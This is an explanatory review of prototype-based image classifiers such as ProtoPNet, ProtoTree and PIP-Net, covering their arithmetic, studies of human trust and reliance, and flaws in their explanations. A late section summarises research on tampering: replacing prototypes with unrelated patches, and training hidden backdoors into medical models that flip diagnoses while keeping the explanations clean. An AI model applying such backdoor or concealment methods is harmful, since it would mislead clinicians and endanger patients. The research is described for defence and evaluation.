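# Working with prototype classifiers: how people read, correct and rely on case-based explanations

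## What does a prototype classifier show its user?

A prototype classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts new cases into classes by measuring how closely each one resembles prototypes, which are stored examples, or parts of examples, from its training data. Given a photograph of a bird, it can name a species, show a few crops from older photographs, such as a head or a wing, and mark the places in the new photograph that resemble them. Ornithologists explain identifications in much the same way, and radiologists compare a suspected tumour with typical images of tumours. Researchers have built prototype classifiers for skin lesions, ultrasound scans and recordings of brain activity, where a doctor has to decide whether to accept the model's classification.

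Most deep neural networks turn an image into a label through a long chain of calculations that no user can follow, so any explanation has to come from a second procedure applied afterwards. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, warned that such a procedure can produce several convincing but conflicting explanations for a single classification, none of them the real reason for it. A prototype classifier shows the user the comparisons from which it computed its prediction. The broader term "example-based explanation" covers any display of past cases, including cases that a search program retrieved after the model made its prediction.

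This guarantee covers only the arithmetic. A person who looks at two crops side by side may not see the similarity that the model computed, or may not notice when that similarity is a poor reason for the label. Both depend on details of the calculation that the display leaves out.

### One image through ProtoPNet

Most later prototype classifiers derive from ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *This Looks Like That*, published at NeurIPS in 2019, and trained it to recognise 200 species of bird and 196 models of car.

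A bird photograph enters the network as a square of 224 by 224 pixels. A convolutional neural network, a standard type of image network that passes small filters over a picture, condenses it into a feature map. This is a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and each cell holds a list of numbers (128, 256 or 512 of them, depending on the version) that encode what the filters picked up around that spot. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network can therefore measure the distance d between a prototype and each of the 49 cells, and it converts each distance into a similarity:

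similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. Ignoring ε, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69, a squared distance of 0.1 gives 2.40, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.62. These scores are not percentages, and a user who has never seen the formula cannot tell whether 4 is high.

The network keeps only the largest of the 49 values, the one from the best-matching patch. This value is the prototype's similarity score for the image, which measures how strongly the part is present anywhere in the image. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against a head prototype of a Brewer's sparrow.

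What remains is a weighted sum and a conversion into probabilities. The network multiplies each similarity score by a weight that it learned in training and adds up the products for each class. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each class score and divides each result by the total, so that the outputs add up to 1. Take an invented case with two classes and two prototypes in each:

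| Prototype | Similarity score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| A2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B1 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| B2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

Class A scores 2.2 and class B scores 1.4. Since e to the power of 2.2 is about 9.03 and e to the power of 1.4 is about 4.06, class A gets a probability of 9.03 / (9.03 + 4.06), or 0.69, and class B gets 0.31.

Softmax depends only on the gap between the class scores, so an image that hardly resembled anything, with class scores of 0.8 and 0, would also give class A a probability of 0.69. One thing the explanation adds to the prediction is the similarity scores, which let a user tell the two cases apart, at least in principle, when the probability alone does not.

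Real explanations have the same form but more rows. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, ProtoPNet matched the bird's head to a prototypical woodpecker head with a score of 6.499 and its wing to a prototypical wing with a score of 4.392. It did the same with the other prototypes of that species and those of every other species, and the red-bellied woodpecker class scored highest.

### How a prototype becomes a piece of a real photograph

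A prototype is a list of numbers, and the calculation so far doesn't require it to be something a person could look at. At the start of training, it corresponds to no image. Chen and colleagues train the network in a way that ties each prototype to an image.

Training first adjusts the filters and the prototypes together. Besides penalising wrong answers, the training objective includes a cluster cost, which pulls some patch of every training image towards a prototype of its own class, and a separation cost, which pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other classes. The next step, projection, searches all training images of each prototype's class for the patch whose encoding is nearest to the prototype, and replaces the prototype with that encoding. The patch shown to the user is therefore the source of the numbers the classifier uses in its calculation.

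During the earlier stage, a prototype counts 1 towards its own class and −0.5 towards every other class. After projection, the last stage readjusts the weights and drives the negative ones towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on reasoning of the form "this is species B because it lacks the look of species A", which is harder to display. This can noticeably change a prediction. If the −0.5 weights stayed in place in the invented case above, the class scores would be 1.8 and 0.75, and class A would get 0.74 instead of 0.69.

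Overwriting a prototype with the nearest real patch can change predictions, because the two rarely match exactly. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the top two classes are far enough apart. The required gap is 2m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the prototypes may move. Even with δ close to zero, ten prototypes per class require a gap of almost 14 points, more than twice the score of that woodpecker's head. The theorem therefore covers only predictions with a wide margin. For close calls, where users most need help, the effect of overwriting needs to be checked on data.

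The program also needs a rule for choosing which crop to show, because a cell of the feature map has no sharp outline in the photograph. It runs the source photograph through the network, enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the picture, and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the pixels in the top 5 per cent for similarity. It enlarges the new image's grid in the same way to make a heat map of where the match lies. The rectangle and heat map illustrate a comparison that the program made between two lists of numbers.

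Other branches of machine learning use the word "prototype" more loosely. Li and colleagues point out that in few-shot learning, where a model has to recognise a class from a handful of examples, a prototype is often the average of those examples and need not look like any of them. In ProtoPNet, projection prevents a prototype from being an average that resembles no training example.

On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same networks without a prototype layer, and with two of the six underlying networks it was more accurate. Adding the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent, about the level of some of the best image models of the time, but it also tripled the number of prototypes behind each answer.

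### The explanation of one case and the set of all prototypes

A user can inspect the explanation of a single case and the full set of prototypes. The explanation shows which prototypes matched, where and how strongly they matched, and what each contributed to the class score. The full set exists before any new case arrives and shows what the model can respond to.

The full set for the bird model has 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of 200 species, and all of them contribute to every prediction. Interfaces show users only the top of this list, and how much of the prediction that covers depends on the model. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, adapted ProtoPNet to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of the head. Their model had 65 prototypes, more than a clinician could reasonably look through for each image.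 Without further changes, four prototypes would have accounted on average for only 42 per cent of the model's reasoning. The team therefore pruned the small weights and retrained. In the model that the clinicians used, four prototypes covered 80 per cent on average, so a clinician who studied those four would still have missed about a fifth of what went into the estimate.

Users also go through the whole set of prototypes to check whether a model has picked up something undesirable, as Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*. The problem is typically a confounder, a feature that goes with a label in the training data but isn't a valid reason for it, such as a ruler that doctors tended to place beside suspicious skin lesions. A single crop can be hard to interpret, so it helps to look at the training patches that score highest against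 the same prototype. When Chen and colleagues did this for three bird prototypes, they found heads of black-footed albatrosses, yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers, and the feet of a gull. Prototypes whose nearest patches came from a mixture of species usually showed background, and the program could prune them automatically.

The full set of prototypes and the explanation of a single case show different things. Suppose that prototype A1 in the invented case is a patch of ruler. Anyone who reads through the set can spot it before the model is used on any patient, but cannot tell from the crop how often it decides a diagnosis. The explanation of the case shows that the ruler supplied 1.8 of class A's 2.2 points. Without it, class A would have 0.4 points against 1.4 for class B, and its probability would drop from 0.69 to 0.27. But if the next ten patients have no ruler in the picture,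 their explanations will not reveal this weakness.

### Shared prototypes, trees and whole cases

Later designs change what a prototype is or how prototypes combine, which changes what a user can inspect. In ProtoPNet each prototype belongs to one class, so two sparrow species with nearly the same eye each need their own eye prototype. *ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020) merges such duplicates after training. It finds pairs of prototypes that score the training images alike, deletes one of the pair, and lets its class use the other, adding the weights together. In one case, a single prototype replaced eighteen from seventeen classes, all of which showed a belly brighter than the wings. With one underlying network, merging cut 2,000 bird prototypes to 400 and left accuracy at 74.7 per cent, against 72.6 per cent for a ProtoPNet that had only 400 prototypes from the start.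 ProtoPool, described in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), starts with a shared pool of prototypes and learns how much each class draws on each one.

Sharing prototypes between classes makes the set shorter and shows a user which classes the model treats as closely related. It also makes explanations harder to interpret, because a match with a shared prototype supports several classes instead of one.

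*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduces ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. Every fork holds one prototype. The network finds the image patch nearest to the prototype and sends the image right with a weight of exp(−d), where d is the distance between the two. At a distance of 0.1, about 90 per cent of the weight goes right and 10 per cent goes left. Each end point holds a probability for every class, and the prediction averages these probabilities using the weight that reaches each end point. After training, yes-or-no forks can replace the graded ones without a loss of accuracy. A pruned tree for the 200 bird species needed about 200 prototypes, a tenth of ProtoPNet's number, and an image passed through eight forks on average.

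The whole tree is small enough to print, and after a wrong prediction a user can trace the path back to the fork that caused it. The tree can also show that a missing feature contributed to a prediction. One tree recognised a scarlet tanager by its red chest, its black wing and the lack of a black stripe near the eye. A ProtoPNet explanation lists the parts that the image resembles, so it cannot easily show that a stripe is missing.

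Whole-case prototypes came before part-based ones. The model of Li and colleagues learned fifteen prototypes for handwritten digits, each standing for an entire image, and drew them with a decoder (a network that turns lists of numbers back into pictures). Chen and colleagues report that this decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes for natural photographs. Their own model uses patches from real training images, so it doesn't need a decoder.

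Some later work in medicine has returned to comparing whole cases. In *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, Tang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025) built a model that searches EEG recordings of brain activity for the brief electrical discharges that mark epilepsy. Neurologists judge these discharges by their shape and by where on the head they appear, and cutting a recording into parts would lose some of this information. The team first trained a version of ProtoPNet, then replaced its learned prototypes with the entire training set of 12,411 one-second recordings. To classify a new recording, the model finds the ten most similar ones and averages their labels. The eight specialists who labelled the recordings disagreed on 81 per cent of them, so each label is the share of specialists who saw a discharge. If five of the ten neighbours have a label of 1 and five have a label of 0.5, the prediction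 is 0.75.

Here the explanation of a case is complete, because ten recordings determine the result and a doctor can look at all ten. But the set of prototypes is now the training data, which nobody will read from end to end. In the published reviews of Tang and colleagues' paper, one reviewer also objected to the storage needed to keep a prototype for every training case. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) lists further versions for time series, graphs and image segmentation.

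### Overriding a prediction and editing the model

One option for a user who disagrees with the display is to override the model, which means deciding against it in a single case. For example, a doctor sees that the model based its diagnosis on a ruler in the photograph, and records class B instead. The override doesn't change the model, so it will make the same mistake on the next photograph with a ruler in it, and a colleague may not catch it.

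An edit is a lasting change that someone makes to the model on an expert's instruction, by removing, revising or adding a prototype. Donnelly and colleagues consider a prototype unused when all the network's weights on it are zero. Removing a prototype without damaging the rest of the model may require retraining or choosing among alternative models of similar accuracy. Either way, the change applies to every later prediction, including those for which the prototype was useful.

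To override a prediction, a person has to be right about one case, but editing a prototype requires being right about a reason that applies across cases nobody has seen yet. A doctor may have good grounds to overrule the model on an unusual patient even when no prototype is at fault. The model can also give the correct diagnosis because of a ruler in the image, which leaves nothing to override, but the prototype should still be removed.

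### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude towards the model, from behaviour, such as whether people override the model at the right moments. Both Nicolson and colleagues and Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use a definition from Lee and See's work on automation, which describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire that asks people how much they agree with statements such as "I trust the algorithm".

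Reliance is how far the model's output changes what a person decides. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. In an example from Schemmer and colleagues, a client distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. A client may also trust an adviser in general and reject a particular tip. The ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues shows why it is risky to infer confidence, trust or reliance from one another, since explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own estimates but had no significant effect on trust or reliance.

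Measuring reliance requires a record of what the person would have decided alone. Nicolson and colleagues therefore had clinicians estimate the age of each fetus three times, at least a day apart, first unaided, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate plus the prototypes. The second round, a prediction-only condition, is needed to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of learning the model's answer.

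For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

A clinician who first estimates 20 weeks, learns that the model's estimate is 24 and settles on 23 has moved three quarters of the way to the model's estimate, so her weight of advice is (20 − 23) / (20 − 24), or 0.75. A value of 0 means that she kept her first estimate, and a value of 1 means that she adopted the model's. A negative value means that she moved away from the model's estimate, and a value above 1 means that she went past it. The ratio becomes erratic when the first estimate and the model's are nearly equal. With a first estimate of 20, a model estimate of 20.1 and a final estimate of 20.5, it is 5. Nicolson and colleagues leave out cases in which the first estimate and the model's differ by less than a week, which they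 count as agreement. Averages can also be ambiguous, because a mean of 0.75 may describe clinicians who all move three quarters of the way, or a group in which three out of four adopt the model's estimate and the fourth ignores it.

That formula doesn't include the true age of the fetus, so a high weight of advice may be good or bad. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is more accurate than the person, and not following it when it is less accurate. Nicolson and colleagues measure this by checking whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the person's unaided estimate, and whether the person then moved closer to the model. This way, they don't have to set a threshold for when an estimate in weeks counts as correct. Moving towards a worse estimate is over-reliance, and failing to move towards a better one is under-reliance.

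Whether the clinician was right to move from 20 to 23 weeks, toward the model's estimate of 24, depends on the true age. If it is 25 weeks, the model was off by one week and her first estimate by five, so her move was appropriate. If it is 19 weeks, the model was off by five weeks and her first estimate by one, so the same move was over-reliance. If she had stayed at 20 when the true age was 25, that would have been under-reliance.

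The definition is explicitly based on the user's behaviour rather than the result, so a move can count as over-reliance even when it improves her estimate. If the truth is 21.5 weeks and she moves from 20 to 22, her error shrinks from 1.5 weeks to half a week. The move still counts as over-reliance because the model's estimate of 24 was further from the truth than her initial one. The size of the move makes no difference, so a shift of one day counts the same as fully adopting the model's estimate. If the person and the model start with the same estimate, the formulas classify the case as appropriate whatever she does next.

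Schemmer and colleagues, who work with classification, count only cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's answer differ and one of them is right. They leave out agreement because, when the person sticks to an answer the AI shares, no one can tell whose judgement the final answer reflects. They calculate two separate ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

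If a person is wrong and the AI right in 20 cases, and the person switches to the AI's answer in 15 of them, relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 0.75. The other five cases are under-reliance. If the person is right and the AI wrong in another 10 cases, and the person keeps their own answer in 4 of them, relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. The other six cases are over-reliance. This person readily accepts good advice but is poor at rejecting bad advice, a difference that a single average would hide. A display of prototypes would need to help them reject bad advice.

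In these 30 cases, the person alone would have been right 10 times and the AI alone 20 times, while together they are right 19 times. The advice nearly doubled the person's score, but always following the AI would have done slightly better. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. To meet that standard, the person would have to keep their own answer in six of the ten cases where the AI is wrong, instead of four. Nicolson and colleagues judge each case separately and would find appropriate reliance in 19 of the 30. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same behaviour shows "appropriate reliance".

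The stricter test proved hard to pass in the experiment for which Schemmer and colleagues devised it. They asked 200 people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, with advice from an AI that was wrong in half of the selected cases. Some participants also saw an explanation without prototypes, which showed the words that had most influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 39 per cent with the explanation and 30 per cent without it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while relative self-reliance stayed at about 70 per cent. People thus accepted more good advice without accepting noticeably more bad advice. Their accuracy after advice was still not significantly better than their accuracy alone, so the team did not count their reliance as appropriate.

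The same authors point out that if an AI's errors are random, no explanation can help a person tell its wrong answers from its right ones. The best policy is then to follow either the person or the AI, whichever is better on average. A person can pick out wrong answers only if those answers have something recognisable in common. For a prototype classifier, this means that the matches behind a wrong prediction have to look visibly different from the matches behind a correct one.

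## Do people see the likeness that the model computes?

ProtoPNet computes likeness by comparing lists of numbers, and nothing in its training makes the result match what a user sees when comparing the pictures. The network is trained to tell classes apart, and a faint texture that people overlook may help with that as much as a beak does.

Users may not recognise what a crop shows, or may see no resemblance between it and the matched part of the new image. They may also see a clear resemblance that contributed little to the score, and then nothing prompts them to doubt the explanation.

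### What laypeople see

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* reports a study in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the output of seven methods. These included ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool. Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype shift relative to one another, SPARROW adds training terms meant to keep each prototype narrow in scope and distinct from the rest, and TesNet is trained so that the prototypes of a class encode unrelated features. The baseline, ACE, groups image segments that a trained network encodes similarly and is not itself a classifier.

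The researchers applied the methods to photographs of 200 bird species, 196 car models and seven groups of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. Workers had to pass a qualifying test without a mistake, and the team mixed in check questions to screen out careless answers. Workers only needed to know what a bird is, not which species it was. The team replaced ProtoPNet's rectangles with outlines that follow the heat map, because a rectangle can include part of the bird even when the match lies in the background.

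In one task, workers saw two prototypes on their own, imagined someone pointing at the marked region and saying "this is a bird because of this part", and chose the better one, both or neither. In the matching task, they saw two pairs of pictures, each with a prototype and the region that the model had matched to it. They chose the pair whose regions were closer in concept, both or neither. In the guessing task, they saw a photograph with its ten strongest prototypes and guessed which class the model had picked.

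The table gives the percentage of prototypes and matches that workers accepted, and the percentage of model decisions that they guessed correctly.

| Method | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted | Decisions guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
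| ACE | 53.3 | 30.6 | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

Workers accepted fewer than half of each method's matches. They accepted 90 per cent of ProtoTree's prototypes as sensible, but only 35 per cent of its matches. ProtoPNet's matches did only ten percentage points better than pairs of segments from ACE, which is not trained to classify.

These percentages may be somewhat too low. The instructions asked workers to select the closer pair, so they could have passed over a fair match shown next to an excellent one. The team also reports how many comparisons it collected (1,984 for the matching task) but not how many people made them, so a few prolific workers could have influenced the result. Still, the low figures agree with similarity ratings from HIVE, an earlier study of lay users.

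In the guessing task, workers guessed ProtoPNet's decision correctly 96 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence that they saw the likeness. The display gave every prototype a class number and a confidence value, and the instructions told workers to look at the class numbers. Someone could tally the numbers without looking at a single bird, so the high score shows only that people can follow the vote count. The team also used only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes alone reproduced the model's decision. ProtoPool's ten strongest prototypes reproduced only 12 per cent of its decisions. Each of its prototypes also supports several classes, and workers guessed fewer than half of its decisions correctly.

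A model can be accurate even when its matches are poor, because softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. TesNet reached about 88 per cent accuracy on the seven animal groups with seven prototypes in total, and those prototypes barely resembled the regions they matched.

### What medical readers see

Experts might do better than laypeople, because they know which features matter. Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues (2025), in *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, tested this with two experienced radiologists. The team had trained ProtoPNet to tell benign from cancerous lesions in digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from X-rays taken at several angles. The radiologists gave scores from 1 to 5, and the team counted 3 or more as acceptable.

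The five benign prototypes averaged 3.4 for clinical significance, and the five malignant ones averaged 1.9. One of the two radiologists accepted two of the malignant prototypes, and the other accepted none. One radiologist accepted 14 of 22 randomly chosen matches, and the other accepted 10. When the radiologists saw the five strongest matches for each of 22 lesions, their trust in the classifications averaged 2.55.

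A weak model may be part of the reason. The team had only 200 scans from 101 patients, and the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on cancerous and benign lesions) was 0.70. One radiologist's comment is still worrying. She noticed that parts of the explanations conflicted with the signs radiologists learn to look for, but supposed that the computer "probably reads in a different grayscale". A user who reasons this way can excuse any bad match, which defeats the purpose of showing the matches.

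In *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026), raters were more positive about prototypes for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The method first learns 1,000 recurring patterns from unlabelled ECGs. It then assigns to each diagnosis the patterns that best separate patients with and without the condition, and projects those patterns onto real recordings. The comparison model learned its prototypes directly from labelled cases, as ProtoPNet does.

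Seven final-year medical students trained in reading ECGs rated 20 cases covering four diagnoses. They judged 91.4 per cent of ProtoSSL's prototypes to be good examples of the diagnosis, against 66.4 per cent for the comparison model. For the match between prototype and patient, the figures were 82.9 and 67.9 per cent. The percentages are imprecise with only seven raters, but all seven rated ProtoSSL higher. This follows from the reported p-value of 0.0156, which is the lowest the test can produce with seven people and occurs only when they all favour the same model.

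The model with the less convincing prototypes was slightly more accurate on this dataset. Given a random recording with a condition and a random one without it, the comparison model ranks them correctly about 90 per cent of the time and this version of ProtoSSL 88 per cent. Song and colleagues infer that training on labels can favour patterns that separate diagnoses well but look less typical to a reader. The students saw only cases that both models had classified correctly, so we can't tell from the ratings whether a wrong prediction would have looked less convincing.

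### Changes that people barely notice

Human ratings can show that a match looks poor, but not that a good-looking match produced the score. To test whether it did, researchers alter the image and measure how the score changes. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa. They found exceptions in both directions.

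One experiment started with correctly classified bird photographs in which ProtoPNet had, for example, matched a head prototype to the bird's head. A program then adjusted the pixels in small steps to make another place, such as the stomach, more similar to the prototype and the head less similar. It could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for a person to see. Afterwards the network matched the head prototype to the stomach, sometimes with a very high score, and still named the right species.

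Hoffmann and colleagues repeated this on 200 photographs, trying the five strongest prototypes in each. They moved at least one of the five in 99.5 per cent of photographs with one underlying network and 93 per cent with another. Training the networks on images with similar noise cut these rates to 34 and 27 per cent, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Such noise doesn't arise by accident, so the experiment shows how fragile the matches are, but not how often they are wrong in normal use.

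Their other experiment, which involved no attacker, used JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller but leaves faint distortions. The team heavily compressed the photographs of 100 randomly chosen bird species, left those of the other 100 alone, and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture, as might happen when images come from different sources. On test photographs with the same pattern of compression, three networks were right 80 to 82 per cent of the time. On uncompressed test photographs, their accuracy dropped to between 45 and 50 per cent.

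The similarity scores also fell sharply, even though the photographs looked nearly the same. A user would have seen one bird's head matched with another, with no sign that compression contributed to the score. Compression was a confounder, like the ruler beside a skin lesion, but a user can see a ruler in a crop. A hospital could have the same problem if most of its cancer images came from one scanner and most of its healthy ones from another. Looking through the prototypes would not reveal this, so someone would have to process the same image in different ways and compare the scores.

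A fairly simple change to training reduces this fault. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed training images at random, regardless of species, and the scores became steadier, although some unexplained jumps remained. Accuracy was between 75 and 78 per cent on both compressed and uncompressed photographs, close to that of ordinary ProtoPNets.

### Whether the highlighted patch drives the score

The heat map can also mislead by highlighting the wrong place. ProtoPNet makes the map by enlarging its grid of similarities as if each cell depended only on the patch beneath it, but in a deep network a cell's value may depend on the entire image.

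In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested this by blacking out the most strongly highlighted pixels, up to 2 per cent of the image, and measuring the share of the similarity score that remained. That share should be small if the highlighted pixels drive the score and close to 1 if they are irrelevant. The team compared the enlarged grid, relevance propagation, which traces the score back through the network's layers to individual pixels, and a random choice of pixels. The table shows the average share that remained for patches in new images, using the same type of underlying network for every result.

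| Model and images | Enlarged grid | Relevance propagation | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

ProtoTree's own highlighting was barely better than random at identifying the pixels that affect the similarity score. This is partly because its prototypes respond to larger areas than ProtoPNet's, so blacking out 2 per cent of the image lowers the score less. But blacking out the same number of pixels chosen by relevance propagation lowered the score far more, so the enlarged grid that ProtoTree uses for highlighting was also selecting the wrong pixels.

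The error can make a sound model look biased. The enlarged grid placed 51.9 per cent of the patches that ProtoTree matched in new bird photographs almost entirely in the background, while relevance propagation placed only 0.5 per cent there. An expert who saw twigs and leaves in the crops might have asked to remove prototypes that were responding to the bird. For ProtoPNet, which used photographs cropped to the bird, the share in the background fell only from 8.8 to 8.0 per cent.

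This also makes the Mechanical Turk workers' judgments harder to interpret. The outlines they saw came from the models' heat maps, so some of the matches they rejected may have been reasonable comparisons with the wrong pixels marked. Better highlighting could fix those without retraining. It would not fix the compression problem, because a correctly placed outline around a bird's head still doesn't show which property of the head the network used. Xu-Darme and colleagues also caution that a model can focus on the right object and still use information that people can't interpret.

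### What a user could miss in a tampered model

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, examined what someone with full access to a model could hide behind its prototypes. They began with ProtoViT, a 2024 model that uses vision transformers and, like ProtoPNet, includes a projection step. Vision transformers are a newer kind of image network that divides a picture into tiles and relates them to each other. They replaced the prototypes of a bird classifier with the patches from car photographs that had the most similar encodings, then briefly retrained the model.

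The model still recognised birds without bird prototypes. With the best of three underlying networks, its accuracy was 85.7 per cent, compared with 87.2 per cent for a model with bird prototypes. The drop was larger with the weakest network, from 84.5 to 77.8 per cent. In one explanation, the model matched the eye of a least auklet, a small seabird, to a car headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4. Each prototype came from a real photograph, and the model used it exactly as the display showed, but the explanation was of no use to a birdwatcher.

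Anyone would notice car prototypes in a bird classifier, but people could miss a subtler substitution, especially if the display contains only small crops. Baniecki and Biecek took prototypes from 13 bird species that the classifier was not meant to recognise. The crops still came from birds, and accuracy fell by only 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points.

The usual check is to look at more patches for each prototype, but this can create false confidence. In the car-based model, one prototype grouped black bird wings with black car doors. Viewers can easily conclude that it stands for a dark panel, which Baniecki and Biecek warn is a guess about what the model computes. Because of confirmation bias, people who look for a resemblance tend to find one.

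The same paper describes backdoors, hidden rules that someone trains into a model so that a particular mark in the input changes the answer. The target was PIP-Net, a 2023 prototype model, trained here to classify skin lesions or bone X-rays. A small pattern in a corner of the image changed the prediction, for instance from benign to malignant, in about 85 per cent of cases. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to 5 percentage points, and with one network it hardly changed.

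In a crude backdoor attack, a prototype may highlight the added pattern and reveal the attack. Baniecki and Biecek therefore trained some models to keep the explanation close to the one for the unmarked image, and others to show misleading evidence for the new diagnosis. A doctor who checked the prototypes would see parts of the lesion, but no sign that the pattern in the corner of the picture had determined the result.

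These attacks require control over training or access to the finished model, so the practical defence is to know who trained the model, on what data, and who could have changed it since. Baniecki and Biecek also suggest that concept bottleneck models would be harder to manipulate this way. These models first predict features that people have named and labelled, so a user can check whether a named feature is in the picture.

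### Whether newer models have the same faults

Most of the direct evidence concerns older designs. The 2021 experiments with noise and compression used only ProtoPNet, and the 2023 pixel-deletion test covered ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Xu-Darme and colleagues note that ProtoPShare, ProtoPool, Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet reuse the same drawing code, so the misplaced highlights probably affect them too. The ProtoViT results show that a newer network can classify well with prototypes that make no sense to people, but they come from deliberately altered models.

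Some evidence comes from newer models without such alterations. PIP-Net is designed to abstain when an image resembles nothing it has learned. Yet the skin and X-ray models that Baniecki and Biecek trained treated about 65 per cent of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained. In the 2026 ECG study, the students rejected about a third of the matches from the model trained on labels and 17 per cent of those from ProtoSSL, although every prediction was correct.

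### Remedies for ambiguous, inconsistent and misplaced matches

A single patch doesn't show which of its properties the model uses. A patch from a round red head might stand for redness, roundness or heads in general. ProtoConcepts, which Ma and colleagues proposed in 2023, addresses this by showing several patches for each prototype. If the other patches show a red wing and a red belly, the common factor is probably colour. An expert can also split a prototype by hand if its patches mix several concepts. Neither approach helps when the common factor is something people can't see, such as compression.

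PIP-Net's training is designed to make its matches more consistent. The network receives two altered versions of the same image and is penalized if corresponding patches activate different prototypes. For each patch, it assigns every prototype a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The penalty is calculated by multiplying the two versions' weights for each prototype, adding up the products and taking the negative logarithm. In an invented example with three prototypes, if both versions of a patch have weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the sum is 0.815 and the penalty is 0.20. If the second version instead has weights of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, the sum falls to 0.0925 and the penalty rises to 2.38.

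This teaches the network to ignore whatever alterations the developers include, so it should help against compression if that is one of them. It addresses the Mechanical Turk workers' complaint less directly, because they compared patches from different photographs. A prototype that responds to two versions of one wing can still respond to something quite unlike a wing elsewhere.

*ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) addresses misplaced highlights by restricting the network's input. A segmentation model, which divides a picture into regions such as a bird or its head, supplies a set of crops, and the classifier processes each crop separately. A match can then depend only on what is inside its crop, even if the heat map is imprecise.

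On uncropped bird photographs, ProtoMask scored 30 per cent on a measure of how much its explanations overlap with the background, compared with 56 per cent for ProtoPNet and 77 per cent for PIP-Net. Its accuracy was 73 per cent, higher than ProtoPNet's 63 per cent and about the same as PIP-Net's 72 per cent. The comparison may be unfair to PIP-Net, because the team trained it with a coarser grid than its developers used.

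ProtoMask scored only 6 per cent on consistency, which measures whether a prototype matches the same part of the bird from one photograph to the next. ProtoPNet scored 64 per cent and PIP-Net 46. The segmentation model often divided similar birds in different ways, and many prototypes covered most of the animal. Users could tell more reliably that the match lay on the bird, but they would learn less about which part of it mattered.

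Meinert and colleagues used only automatic measures, so nobody knows whether people understand ProtoMask's explanations better. The Mechanical Turk comparison did not include ProtoConcepts or PIP-Net. Among the remedies tested on people, ProtoSSL improved the ratings given by seven medical students, and TesNet produced much more recognisable prototypes than ProtoPNet but only slightly better matches. SPARROW's training was designed to make prototypes coherent, but workers accepted fewer of its prototypes and fewer of its matches than they did for the original ProtoPNet.

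## Do prototypes help lay users notice when the model is wrong?

To test whether prototypes help people reject wrong predictions, researchers have to show participants a mix of correct and wrong predictions and count how many of the wrong ones they reject.

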